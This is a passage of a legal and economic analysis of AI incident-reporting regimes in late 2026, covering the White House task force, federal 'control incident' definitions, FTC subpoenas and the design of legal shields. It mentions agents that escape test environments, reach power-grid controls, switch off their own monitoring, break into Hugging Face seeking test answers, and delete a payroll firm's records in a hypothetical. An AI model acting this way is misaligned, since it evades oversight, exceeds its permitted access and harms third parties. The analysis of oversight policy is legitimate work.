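The following week the task force's four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon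 official and a vice chair of the task force, took charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites.

The demand has no clear legal basis. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump's June executive order on AI and cybersecurity does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. Daws' *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) explains that the task force exists partly to carry out an accord that the White House reached with six frontier developers in September. Trump has called that accord "morally binding", which suggests that no court would enforce it. A presidential task force cannot impose a legal duty on private companies without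 a statute, and none of these accounts mentions one.

The government may still identify one. On 4 November Michael said the task force would publish all the laws that apply to American AI labs "in the next week or two", according to Bensinger's *Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still described this as a plan in a newsletter that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised on 23 November.

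Unless such a law is found, a report that answers the October demand is legally voluntary, whatever the White House calls it. A developer that doesn't report breaks no federal reporting rule, although it may anger a government that has many other powers over it.

Whether a report is mandatory or voluntary affects its legal protection, because the 2002 law on critical infrastructure information protects only voluntary submissions. Suppose again that a company's agent reaches the controls of a power network before an engineer stops it. If the company told CISA, the 2002 law might protect its report because the White House had no legal power to compel it. But a company that took the word "obligation" literally might not think to ask for that protection.

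Confidentiality is less certain for a report that goes to the task force. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not bodies whose only function is to advise the president. Reuters describes the task force as a group of advisers, while Bensinger calls it an intergovernmental agency. Even if the Act doesn't cover the task force's own files, it does cover Michael's department and most of the other places where a report might end up, because they are agencies. The developer would then probably have to rely on Exemption 4, and the accounts of the task force's October statements mention no promise of secrecy that would support the developer's claim.

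A developer that reports nothing faces no stated penalty, but one that voluntarily files a candid report creates evidence against itself. A misleading report may be criminal, since knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is generally a crime even if no law required the statement. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend silence or a very short report, which is almost the opposite of what the task force wanted.

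The demand for "immediate" disclosure is also vague about when the delay begins. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic told the police more than two months after the tip, but perhaps only a week or two after it noticed. A statute would normally specify the starting point, as California's does by counting from the developer's discovery of the incident.

### Voluntary practices for incidents and near misses

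On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They were CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards.

According to Hoefer, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was an attacker, such as someone who hid malicious instructions in a web page that the agent read. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies also set up channels for companies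 to share information about both.

These definitions cover much more than the state AI laws do. The visa applications look like a control incident, although they hurt nobody. The agent that reached the power network's controls would probably also count as an incident rather than a near miss, because it had already crossed a boundary when the engineer stopped it. A near miss might be an agent that found a password it should not have had but did not use it. Only the developer is likely to know about an event like that, so the government depends almost entirely on the developer's willingness to report it.

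The channels do not seem to have any legal protection of their own. Hoefer mentions none and treats the legal risk of a candid report as an unsolved problem. The agencies could promise confidentiality, which would strengthen a company's claim under Exemption 4. But they could not create an evidentiary privilege or stop a state from using a report, because guidance cannot override the laws that let courts admit a report and states act on it.

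Existing cyber laws might protect some of the reports, but Congress wrote those laws for attacks on computer systems. The agencies call an incident a cybersecurity incident when a computer system or its information is the target, and a control incident when the AI system is the source. An agent breaking into another company's network is both, so a report of it might qualify for protection. A report that an agent had switched off its own monitoring would be harder to fit under those laws.

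The practices also include keeping tamper-resistant logs, analysing the root cause of an incident and writing an after-action report. These steps help prevent further incidents, but they also produce documents that a plaintiff would want. AI developers have no equivalent of the privilege that protects hospitals' root cause analyses, although they may be able to claim attorney privilege if their lawyers direct the work. A developer that follows the government's advice more thoroughly may therefore have to hand over more in a lawsuit.

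### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

While the task force was asking for reports, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already demanding documents from Anthropic and OpenAI by subpoena. It confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the inquiry began in the summer and concerns possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

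Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The inquiry began before Anthropic's October disclosures, so they could not have prompted it, but they may have given the FTC more to ask about.

The FTC was using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not need an incident reporting law. If a company ignores an FTC subpoena, the agency can ask a court to enforce it. A developer could therefore send an account of an incident to the task force voluntarily and be compelled to give the same account to the FTC a week later.

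Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also one of the task force's four leaders, so the head of an agency that is investigating AI companies helps run the body that wants their reports. Pilots, by contrast, can report to NASA instead of their regulator, the FAA. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the task force has one subcommittee for incident reporting and response and another for law enforcement. The public accounts of the task force do not address whether the first can pass reports to the second, which a developer would want to know.

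Sending reports to a private body might reduce this problem. Daws reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the task force's chair, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also collected incident reports, as INPO does for nuclear plants, developers could disclose incidents to a body that could not prosecute them. The reports would not be federal records unless the organisation passed them to the government. Plaintiffs could still try to subpoena them, and the public might learn even less than it does now.

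### Conflicting accounts of the November meeting

The task force met again on Thursday 12 November. Reuters, citing an administration spokesperson, reports that Michael talked about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Reuters also reports a separate discussion about how to encourage critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". EconoTimes, which relies on the Reuters report, stresses that these were possible approaches, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection.

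Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, however, describes a recommendation that federal agencies limit liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer, for AI companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents. It presents the recommendation as a reversal of the threats in October.

The CSIS newsletter makes it possible to reconcile much of this. In Newsroom America's summary, the task force did urge agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. But the recommendation was for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. The task force argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be out of date as AI makes attackers more capable. It also wanted stronger protection from punitive regulatory action for infrastructure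 operators, and clearer reporting rules with less overlap.

Emergent therefore seems right about the 12 months but wrong about who would benefit. It is also the least reliable of these accounts, since it says the meeting was on a Thursday but dates it to 14 November, a Saturday. EconoTimes is right that no legal protection exists yet, because a recommendation does not bind agencies. None of these accounts reproduces the recommendation's text, so its exact scope is unclear.

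The recommendation's scope matters a great deal for AI developers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face was plainly a company affected by an AI-driven attack, so it could ask for leniency over any weakness it reported in its own security. OpenAI was responsible for the agents, and the reason for the recommendation hardly applies to it, since a developer cannot easily claim to be surprised by how capable an attacker its own model was. But according to EconoTimes, the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so on a generous reading OpenAI was a victim too. An agency that adopts the recommendation should specify in its rules whether a developer in this position qualifies. Otherwise, a developer might get leniency for an incident it caused.

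The word "voluntarily" could cause a separate dispute. In October the task force told AI developers that disclosure was not voluntary. If the November recommendation covers some of them, an agency could argue that a developer that reported was only following White House instructions and had earned no leniency. The developer would have the stronger argument, since no law required the report, but relying on that argument would be risky.

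The same word would exclude infrastructure operators that already have to report attacks. This is consistent with the inducement argument, but a pipeline company with a legal duty to report might then get less leniency than a company without one, even if both described the same mistake equally frankly.

### The limits of a federal promise

Even if every federal regulator adopted the recommendation and applied it to AI developers, a developer that reported an incident would not know what would happen after the 12 months. "Flexibility" might mean that a regulator will never penalise the incident, or only that it will wait, in which case the developer has supplied the evidence for a later case. The FAA's waiver for pilots is clearer on this point. It also comes from the agency that would otherwise impose the penalty, while the task force can only urge other agencies to hold back.

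The federal promise of leniency would not bind the states or stop people harmed by an AI system from suing. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four days after the task force met, over an incident that OpenAI had already made public. The promise would not have prevented that suit or kept OpenAI's own account of the incident out of it.

Cooperating might even weaken a developer's position in those cases. CIRCIA lets companies share their lawyers' conclusions with CISA without losing legal privilege, but an agency's promise of leniency would not preserve privilege.

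The promise would most help companies that mainly fear a federal regulator. A bank that its federal supervisors might penalise for weak security could gain a lot from 12 months of leniency, even if customers could still sue. AI developers have fewer federal rules to break, but the FTC is an important regulator for them. A clear commitment from the FTC might therefore encourage more reporting by developers than a general recommendation to the whole government. The FTC would face an awkward decision about whether the commitment also covered incidents it was already investigating.

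Congress could go further and keep AI incident reports out of state courts, as it did with highway surveys. Businesses understand that a statute protects them better than a promise, as their lobbying to renew the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law suggests.

A broader statute would face opposition. Some senators have proposed a law that would limit technology companies' liability for cyber incidents and states' power to act against those companies. The privacy group EPIC opposes it in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, citing the threats that the rapid spread of AI systems poses to data security. EPIC's objection is especially strong for AI incidents, because state attorneys general have so far done much of the work of holding developers to account. Congress could avoid part of the objection by enacting only a use restriction.

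## What the cases show about filing and candor

A company that has to report an incident still decides whether to file and how much to admit. The table compares the protection each regime offers.

| Regime | Who reports | Duty or choice | Shields | What removes or limits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | Pilots and other aviation workers | Choice | Confidentiality, use restriction, waiver of FAA penalties | Crimes and accidents; for the waiver, also deliberate violations, a recent earlier violation or late filing |
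| FAA company disclosure program | Airlines, repair stations | Choice | Enforcement immunity | Failure to fix the cause; an earlier violation with the same cause |
| NTSB accident forms | Aircraft operators | Duty | None | Not applicable |
| EU aviation law | Individual workers | Both | Confidentiality, enforcement immunity, use restriction, protection from employers | Wilful misconduct or extreme carelessness (all but confidentiality) |
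| Denmark's 2001 law | Pilots, controllers | Duty | Confidentiality, enforcement immunity | For immunity: accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse, late filing |
| US patient safety act of 2005 | Hospitals and other providers | Choice | Confidentiality, evidentiary privilege | A state duty to keep or file the same record |
| State hospital reporting laws | Hospitals | Duty | None from the federal act; some states add their own | Varies by state |
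| Railroad accident reports | Railroads | Duty | Bar on use in damages suits | No effect on regulators or prosecutors |
| Highway hazard data | State and local governments | Condition of federal funding | Evidentiary privilege | Originals that other agencies hold for their own purposes |
| INPO reports to the NRC | The nuclear industry's own safety body | Choice | Confidentiality | Customary release to the public |
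| CIRCIA, once in force | Infrastructure companies | Both | Confidentiality, use restriction, evidentiary privilege, bar on suits over filing | Silence until a subpoena |
| California and New York AI laws | Frontier developers | Duty | Confidentiality | No clear cover for near misses |
| EU AI Act | AI providers | Duty, but companies may volunteer more | Confidentiality | EU rules on access to documents |
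| White House demand of October 2026 | AI companies | Choice, in law | None of its own | Not applicable |

Voluntary reports do not always get better legal protection than mandatory ones, and whether the filer is an individual or a company seems to matter more. Most of the immunity in the table goes to individuals. The FAA offers it to companies that disclose a violation voluntarily and fix the cause, but no regime here clearly gives a company immunity for a report it had to file.

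### A model of the two decisions

Suppose the law requires a company to report an incident. Let q be the chance that the regulator finds out if the company stays silent, F the penalty for silence, and L the legal cost of filing, such as the lawsuits that a report may bring. A company that cares only about money will file if the penalty it expects for silence is at least as large as the cost of filing:

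qF ≥ L

It then decides whether to include a damaging detail, such as an engineer's warning that managers ignored. Let r be the chance that the regulator notices the omission, and D the extra legal cost of including the detail. If the penalty for leaving it out is also F, the company includes it when:

rF ≥ D

In a hypothetical case, a company faces a $1 million penalty if it is caught either failing to report an incident or leaving out the details. Filing costs $300,000, and the chance of being caught for silence is 0.5. The expected penalty for silence is therefore $500,000, so the company files. Including details of the incident would cost another $400,000, but the regulator has only a 0.05 chance of noticing that they are missing. Because the expected penalty for the omission is only $50,000, the company leaves them out, and the regulator gets a report that is on time but has little useful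 information.

A use restriction that cut the cost of disclosing the detail to $40,000 would reverse the second decision. An audit that raised the chance of noticing the omission to 0.5 would also reverse it, because the expected penalty would then be $500,000. Inspection can therefore substitute for legal protection. A larger fine could too, but at the original detection rate it would have to reach $8 million.

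However, a sensible company thinks about both decisions before it files anything. The next table gives the total expected cost of each option.

| Situation | Stay silent | File without the detail | File with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, few checks (q = 0.5, r = 0.05) | $500,000 | $350,000 | $700,000 |
| Use restriction cuts D to $40,000 | $500,000 | $350,000 | $340,000 |
| Audits of filed reports only (r = 0.5) | $500,000 | $800,000 | $700,000 |
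| Audits and a search for unreported incidents (q = 0.8, r = 0.5) | $800,000 | $800,000 | $700,000 |

If the regulator audits only the companies that file, a company does best by staying silent. To get a candid report without a shield, the regulator must also have a greater than 0.7 chance of catching companies that don't file. A use restriction avoids this problem because it makes candor less risky without making filing more so.

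The effectiveness of a legal duty to report also depends on the chance that a failure to report is detected. If that chance fell to 0.1, the company would expect to lose only $100,000 by staying silent, and it would not file. The duty would then work much like a voluntary scheme, in which a company reports only if reporting costs it very little or brings some benefit. A developer whose agent escapes its limits only within the company's own network is probably in this position.

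The second condition also assumes that the law requires the detail. California requires only a short and plain statement of what happened, so a company that omits its engineer's warning may not have broken any rule, even if auditors find the omission.

### Whether companies and people file

Under the inducement argument, a mandatory report needs no protection. Denmark is the best test of this. After its parliament protected reports that air traffic controllers already had to file, the number filed roughly tripled, although this doesn't show whether the reports were more candid.

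The claim fits the evidence better where a failure to report is likely to be noticed. Aircraft operators send the NTSB accident forms without any promise of protection, and few could hope to conceal a crash. Sweden is harder to fit, because its controllers filed reports frequently even though they had no legal protection. In the model's terms, trust may have led them to expect little harm from filing.

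Inspections have a similar effect on companies. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites two studies in which recently inspected firms were more likely to obey rules requiring them to report their own pollution and violations. The model predicts this if inspections make companies think the regulator would notice if they didn't report.

Legal protection sometimes makes little visible difference to voluntary reports, as with doctors' reports to the FDA about drug reactions. Protection makes reporting less risky, but it does not by itself give anyone a reason to report.

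### Leniency for companies that turn themselves in

Economists have studied these incentives mainly in pollution regulation. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford 1987) models a company that must limit its pollution and report it, where the regulator can't fully enforce either requirement.

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) describes an influential 1994 model by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell in which the regulator offers a lower fine to violators who report themselves. If a violator is indifferent to risk and has a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, a certain fine of $500,000 is just as bad. Offering that fine for a confession leaves the incentive to obey the law unchanged and saves the regulator the cost of inspecting those who confess. The model supports a discount but not a full pardon. A bigger discount might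 bring in more reports, but Stafford notes later work by Robert Innes showing that leniency can also make companies less careful to avoid violations.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a version of this idea in its 1995 Audit Policy. EPA drops the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. A company that meets the other conditions but had no systematic checks gets a 75% reduction. Either way, the company still has to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. It also excludes violations found through monitoring the law requires, so it follows the inducement argument closely.

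EPA cited the number of disclosures as proof of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared what companies disclosed in 137 cases under the policy, covering about 3,400 violations between 1994 and 1999, with the violations EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of the others. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

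The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed that it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. These were real violations, but a regulator worried about toxic releases would have wanted other disclosures first.

Part of the difference was inevitable, since the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the design of the fine explains more of it. Suppose a fraction x of the fine is punitive, and the company sees a chance p that EPA will find the violation anyway. If it confesses, it pays only the remaining fraction, 1 − x, so confession is cheaper when:

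p > 1 − x

About 98% of GTE's potential fine was punitive, so confessing was worthwhile if GTE thought its chance of getting caught was more than about 2%. For a company that had saved a lot by not installing pollution controls, only half the fine might be punitive, and the company would confess only if it thought EPA was more likely than not to catch it.

Pfaff and Sanchirico raise another possibility, that companies feared private lawsuits. Many US environmental laws let citizens sue polluters, and EPA's leniency did not bind private plaintiffs. But a reporting failure that a company has disclosed and corrected generally cannot support such a suit, so companies may have disclosed mainly the violations that were safe to disclose.

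A count of AI incident reports could mislead in the same way. If a regulator offered leniency for control incidents and received hundreds, it would need to know whether the reports covered the worst incidents or only the harmless ones. Companies might disclose small problems to draw attention away from large ones, although Pfaff and Sanchirico had no direct evidence that this happened.

Stafford's own study tests which protections lead facilities to disclose violations. It covers about 631,000 facilities regulated under US hazardous waste law. Only 325, or about 0.05%, disclosed a violation of any environmental law in 2001. Inspectors visited only 3% of the facilities that year but found violations at about 1% of the total.

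Some states had passed laws giving companies that disclosed violations immunity from civil penalties, and others had created an evidentiary privilege for companies' environmental audits. Stafford found that immunity roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of disclosing, which was about 0.02% without it. The privilege had no significant effect. This partly supports the inducement argument, but disclosure remained very rare even with immunity. When Stafford looked only at the roughly 35,000 facilities producing the most waste, the effect of immunity was no longer statistically significant. Those facilities are probably a better guide to how large AI developers would behave.

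Frequently inspected facilities were also more likely to disclose, so leniency seems to work best when companies already fear getting caught.

### Whether reports are complete

The best evidence on candor comes from two experiments, and neither involved a legal shield.

Norway's environmental regulator randomly assigned companies to different kinds of checks. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, found that on-site inspectors detected more violations than companies reported in self-audits. Because assignment was random, it is unlikely that the inspectors simply visited worse companies. Telle interprets the difference as evasion, but some of it may reflect skill, because a trained inspector will notice problems that a company's own staff miss.

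Telle also found that telling companies to expect more audits did not improve their compliance, possibly because the regulator usually responded to violations with warnings. In the model, a higher chance of detection has little effect if the penalty is close to zero. An inspection, however, substantially improved a company's later compliance.

The other experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to submit an audit report every year. A plant that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so plants had a strong reason to file. But they chose and paid their own auditors, and the regulator did little to check the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of ordinary audits falsely reported pollution below the legal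 limit.

The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants also reduced their pollution.

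This is strong evidence that a regulator can get more honest mandatory reports without protecting anyone from the consequences. It can't show how much the repeat readings achieved alone, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. The auditors were also outsiders, so they could respond to better pay and independence from the plant in ways that a company reporting its own mistakes would not.

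An engineer can check a chimney's emissions reading by measuring again. Similarly, a regulator with an AI model's logs can check the company's account, since the logs might show when an agent left its test environment and what it did next. The regulator can't easily check whether the company included its engineers' honest opinion of why a safeguard failed. Inspection is therefore a better substitute for legal protection when a report omits a recorded fact than when it omits a judgment.

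The candor argument is right that a duty to file does not guarantee a complete report. The evidence that legal protection would fix this is much weaker. British Airways crews seemed franker in a confidential program than in a mandatory one, but nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing similar companies that had to file the same report with and without legal protection.

### Whether companies look for problems

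A company can report only what it knows, and finding out can be expensive. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite Occidental Petroleum, which had to check 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas facilities. Kaplow and Shavell's model avoids this problem by assuming that violators already know what they have done. An AI developer that runs huge numbers of tests may likewise have to search its logs to discover that an agent misbehaved, and the search creates records that a plaintiff could ask for.

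This may explain an odd pattern in the research on evidentiary privilege. Stafford found that the privilege did not increase disclosures, but Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, found that companies in states with the privilege released less toxic pollution. Both results can be true if the privilege encouraged companies to find and fix problems without telling the regulator.

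A privilege for AI companies' internal analyses might have the same effect. It could make models safer without producing more reports, so a regulator that judged it by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that it had failed. But neither the regulator nor other developers would learn anything from analyses that companies kept private.

### Do shields reward harm?

Critics object that protecting a report lets the company responsible for an injury escape some of the consequences and takes evidence away from the person it injured. The EPA made a similar objection in the 1990s to state laws it called "secrecy and amnesty" policies. It threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them, even though it offered companies leniency itself.

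Guerrero and Innes provide the best test of the first part of this objection. They compared toxic emissions under different state laws, using 22,408 observations of 93 industries across the fifty states from 1989 to 2003. In their two main estimates, an evidentiary privilege reduced emissions by 15.7% or 8.1%. Complete immunity for companies that reported their own violations increased emissions by 11.7% or 4.5%. Limited discounts like EPA's seemed to reduce emissions, but not all of the estimates were statistically significant. They later published results in the same direction in *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013).

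The objection is therefore strong against complete immunity, which seems to have made companies less careful. It is weaker against more limited protections such as a use restriction, which still allows a penalty for the harm.

These figures warrant some caution. Guerrero and Innes allowed for lasting differences between states and industries, but because states chose their own laws, something else may have changed when a law passed. The emissions data also came from the facilities' own reports. If immunity made companies report their pollution more fully, emissions would appear to rise even if the air was no dirtier.

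The second part of the objection concerns victims, since cleaner air on average does not help someone who cannot prove their case. The best reply is that the proof might never have existed without the legal protection. In the model, the unprotected company leaves the engineer's warning out of its report, so an injured person who obtains the report does not learn of the warning. With a use restriction, the regulator at least learns of it and can order a fix. The injured person is no worse off if they can still question the engineer under oath and obtain the original email.

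This reply fails if the company would have included the detail anyway, or if the protection spreads from the report to other records, such as the hospital analysis that Marietta Jones could not obtain in Kentucky. Protecting AI incident reports would do less harm if the protection covered only what the company wrote for the regulator and left logs, messages and test results open to discovery. That would reduce candor somewhat, because engineers might be more careful in emails, but a victim has a stronger claim to records that the company would have made anyway.

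Leniency is also easier to defend if the companies that receive it later behave better. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to monitoring themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but none among those with worse records.

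Regulators may give the most leniency to companies that don't deserve it. In Stafford's data, disclosing a violation cut a facility's chance of inspection the following year by about four-fifths on average. The absolute drop was largest for facilities with past violations, where a typical facility's chance fell from about 15% to almost zero. That would give a careless company a good reason to confess to something minor. In Toffel and Short's 2007 version, however, facilities with good records benefited most under the Clean Air Act, so the problem may depend on how each program sets its priorities. A regulator can reduce the risk by continuing to inspect companies that report, especially those that have broken the rules before.

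## Two-tier designs for AI, tested on one incident

The pollution programs attached detailed conditions to leniency, such as how soon a company had to fix a violation. Proposals for AI incident reporting have less detail on legal protection and mostly concern which incidents companies should report, and to whom.

### What the main proposals would protect

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposed that companies be required to report some incidents and be free to volunteer others. Members of the public could also report harm they had experienced. The recommendations for these tiers do not include legal protections for reports. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, and its investigations might make up for reports that lack detail.

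Part of their evidence for mandatory reporting comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 voluntary reports from the state over a similar period. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but New York may have required reports on more kinds of event, since the Joint Commission wanted only those that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. New York law also protected hospitals' individual reports, so the figures can't show that mandatory reporting works without legal protection.

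*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a plan published by the Federation of American Scientists, has no mandatory tier. It suggests a voluntary hub, probably at NIST, which does not regulate AI companies. Reporters could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff, and employees would be protected from retaliation. The plan includes no enforcement immunity or evidentiary privilege. The staff might also pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while trying to minimise retribution against companies that came forward. A developer's lawyer would want to know how the staff would limit that retribution. NASA removes pilots' names before it passes on most reports, and without a similar rule the hub would lose much of the benefit of being separate from the regulators.

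The hub could also reward companies that report by giving them earlier or fuller access to its data, which would take nothing from victims. This reward would probably appeal more to small developers than to the largest ones, which already exchange safety information with each other.

Wei and Heim, who studied nine industries, describe penalties for failing to report as a possible incentive in mandatory systems and limited liability protection as a common one in voluntary systems. They leave legislators to decide whether plaintiffs can obtain reports. They also describe a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, because no harm resulted. That reasoning would also protect people whom the law requires to report near misses.

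Wei and Heim are cautious about copying aviation's reporting system. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar one and had NASA run it, but only 23 of 800 US railroads took part. Some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. This suggests that companies won't report even to a recipient they trust if they see no benefit in reporting.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports a narrow mandatory tier in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The brief recommends voluntary channels for near misses and legal protection for companies that share information, but it does not propose a shield for mandatory reports. The members already have a contract that restricts recipients to using shared information for listed safety purposes, but it would not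 stop a court from demanding the information.

The forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. A statute could address this by basing the duty on the incident and what the developer knows about it, so that a message to other developers neither creates the duty nor satisfies it. The statute shouldn't exempt incidents that a developer has already shared, because companies could then avoid reporting to the regulator by telling their competitors first. A message might still show when the developer knew about an incident, which will make some companies more guarded.

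GovAI's brief proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use, and testing safe harbors for early and candid reports. If near-miss reporting becomes mandatory, few important reports will remain voluntary, so a safe harbor would have to cover mandatory reports to make much difference.

A trial could provide some of the missing evidence on candor. A regulator could compare each report with the data that the brief wants developers to preserve and see what the report left out. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison between those with a safe harbor and those without, but even a few detailed comparisons would be better than the surveys and anecdotes available now.

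Besides its proposed safe harbor, IAPS suggests another incentive, a deposit that developers would pay upfront and get back gradually as they took part in good faith. A developer that withheld a report could lose its deposit, much as if it had agreed to a fine in advance. But someone would have to judge good faith, which is difficult when only the developer knows about the unreported incident.

### One incident and four designs

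Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on 2 March. The agent escapes the test environment and enters the server of a payroll company unrelated to the test. The developer's staff stop it the next morning, and the logs seem to show that it only looked around. In February an engineer had warned a manager by email that the test environment could reach the internet, and the manager had put off the repair.

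The developer reports all this to a regulator on 6 March. On 23 March the payroll company discovers that the agent deleted the tax records of 6,000 workers. The company keeps backups for two weeks, so it has already overwritten the last good copy. It traces the connection and calls the developer on 24 March.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were also taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Like that intrusion, the payroll incident would probably fall outside the state AI laws, even after the damage was discovered.

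A law might instead require developers to report serious losses of data or property within 15 days of learning of them, and invite reports of lesser events. Under that law, the March report would be voluntary, and the developer would have to file another by 8 April. The table shows four ways to protect the two reports.

| Design | March report (voluntary) | April report (mandatory) |
|---|---|---|
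| Shields for voluntary reports only | Confidentiality, use restriction, evidentiary privilege | None |
| Equal shields | Confidentiality, use restriction, evidentiary privilege | Confidentiality, use restriction, evidentiary privilege |
| Public mandatory reports, confidential voluntary ones | Confidentiality | None, and the regulator publishes it |
| Use restriction on both, immunity for volunteers | Use restriction, enforcement immunity | Use restriction |

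The use restriction applies to regulators and courts alike. None of the designs protects the developer's original logs and emails, including the engineer's warning.

A state could impose these rules only on its own agencies and courts, so a full version would need an act of Congress. Congress could include them in the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of frontier AI that two representatives introduced on 23 July. According to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill appeared seven weeks after a discussion draft.

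### Shields for voluntary reports only

This design follows the inducement argument. In March the developer can tell the regulator about the engineer's warning without creating a document that anyone can use against it. In April it has to report again, this time without protection, and its lawyers will probably answer only the questions on the form.

The regulator can't use the frank March report as evidence, but officials can use it to work out which emails to demand. The regulator can use the more guarded April report as evidence. The payroll company and the public can request the April report under public records law, but not the March one. The April report may contain little more than a date and the number of lost records. A worker who sues over the lost tax records can show the April report to a jury, and can obtain the engineer's email in discovery if the worker's lawyers think to ask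 for it.

A bigger problem is that the design rewards a developer for reporting a near miss early and then not looking into it any further. After 6 March, the developer could have asked the payroll company to check its files, but if the company had found the damage, the developer would have had to file a second, unprotected report.

### The same shields for both reports

Under an AI law modelled on CIRCIA, the developer would not lose protection by finding the damage, so it would have less reason to avoid looking for it. It could also repeat the engineer's warning in April.

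The regulator probably gets the fullest account under this design, but to penalise the developer it has to prove its case from logs, emails and interviews. It can do that here because the engineer put the warning in writing. If the engineer had only raised it in a meeting, the regulator would depend on what people were willing to say under questioning.

The payroll company and the worker can't obtain either report. They can demand the email and question the engineer under oath, but they have to pay lawyers and experts to work out what the developer has already explained to the regulator. The public gets only what the regulator can publish without identifying the developer, which might be just an annual total.

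Keeping reports from plaintiffs matters more if the government relies on lawsuits to make AI companies careful. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up conflicts over who pays. An evidentiary privilege would make such a policy less effective because plaintiffs would have less evidence.

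### Public mandatory reports and confidential voluntary ones

This design resembles the Institute of Medicine's plan for hospitals, but the Institute also wanted to keep voluntary reports out of court. The design provides only confidentiality, which is closer to what the Federation of American Scientists' hub would offer.

Confidentiality doesn't bind the courts, so the worker's lawyers can obtain both reports and show them to a jury. The regulator can use both in a penalty case. The payroll company and the public can read the April report once the regulator publishes it, but they won't see the March report unless it comes out in a lawsuit.

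In theory, outsiders get a lot of information. But the developer's lawyers can foresee all this on 6 March, when nobody outside the company seems to know about the intrusion. They might well advise the developer to file nothing, or to leave out the engineer's warning. The regulator would then first hear of the incident in April, from a report whose author knew that anyone could read it.

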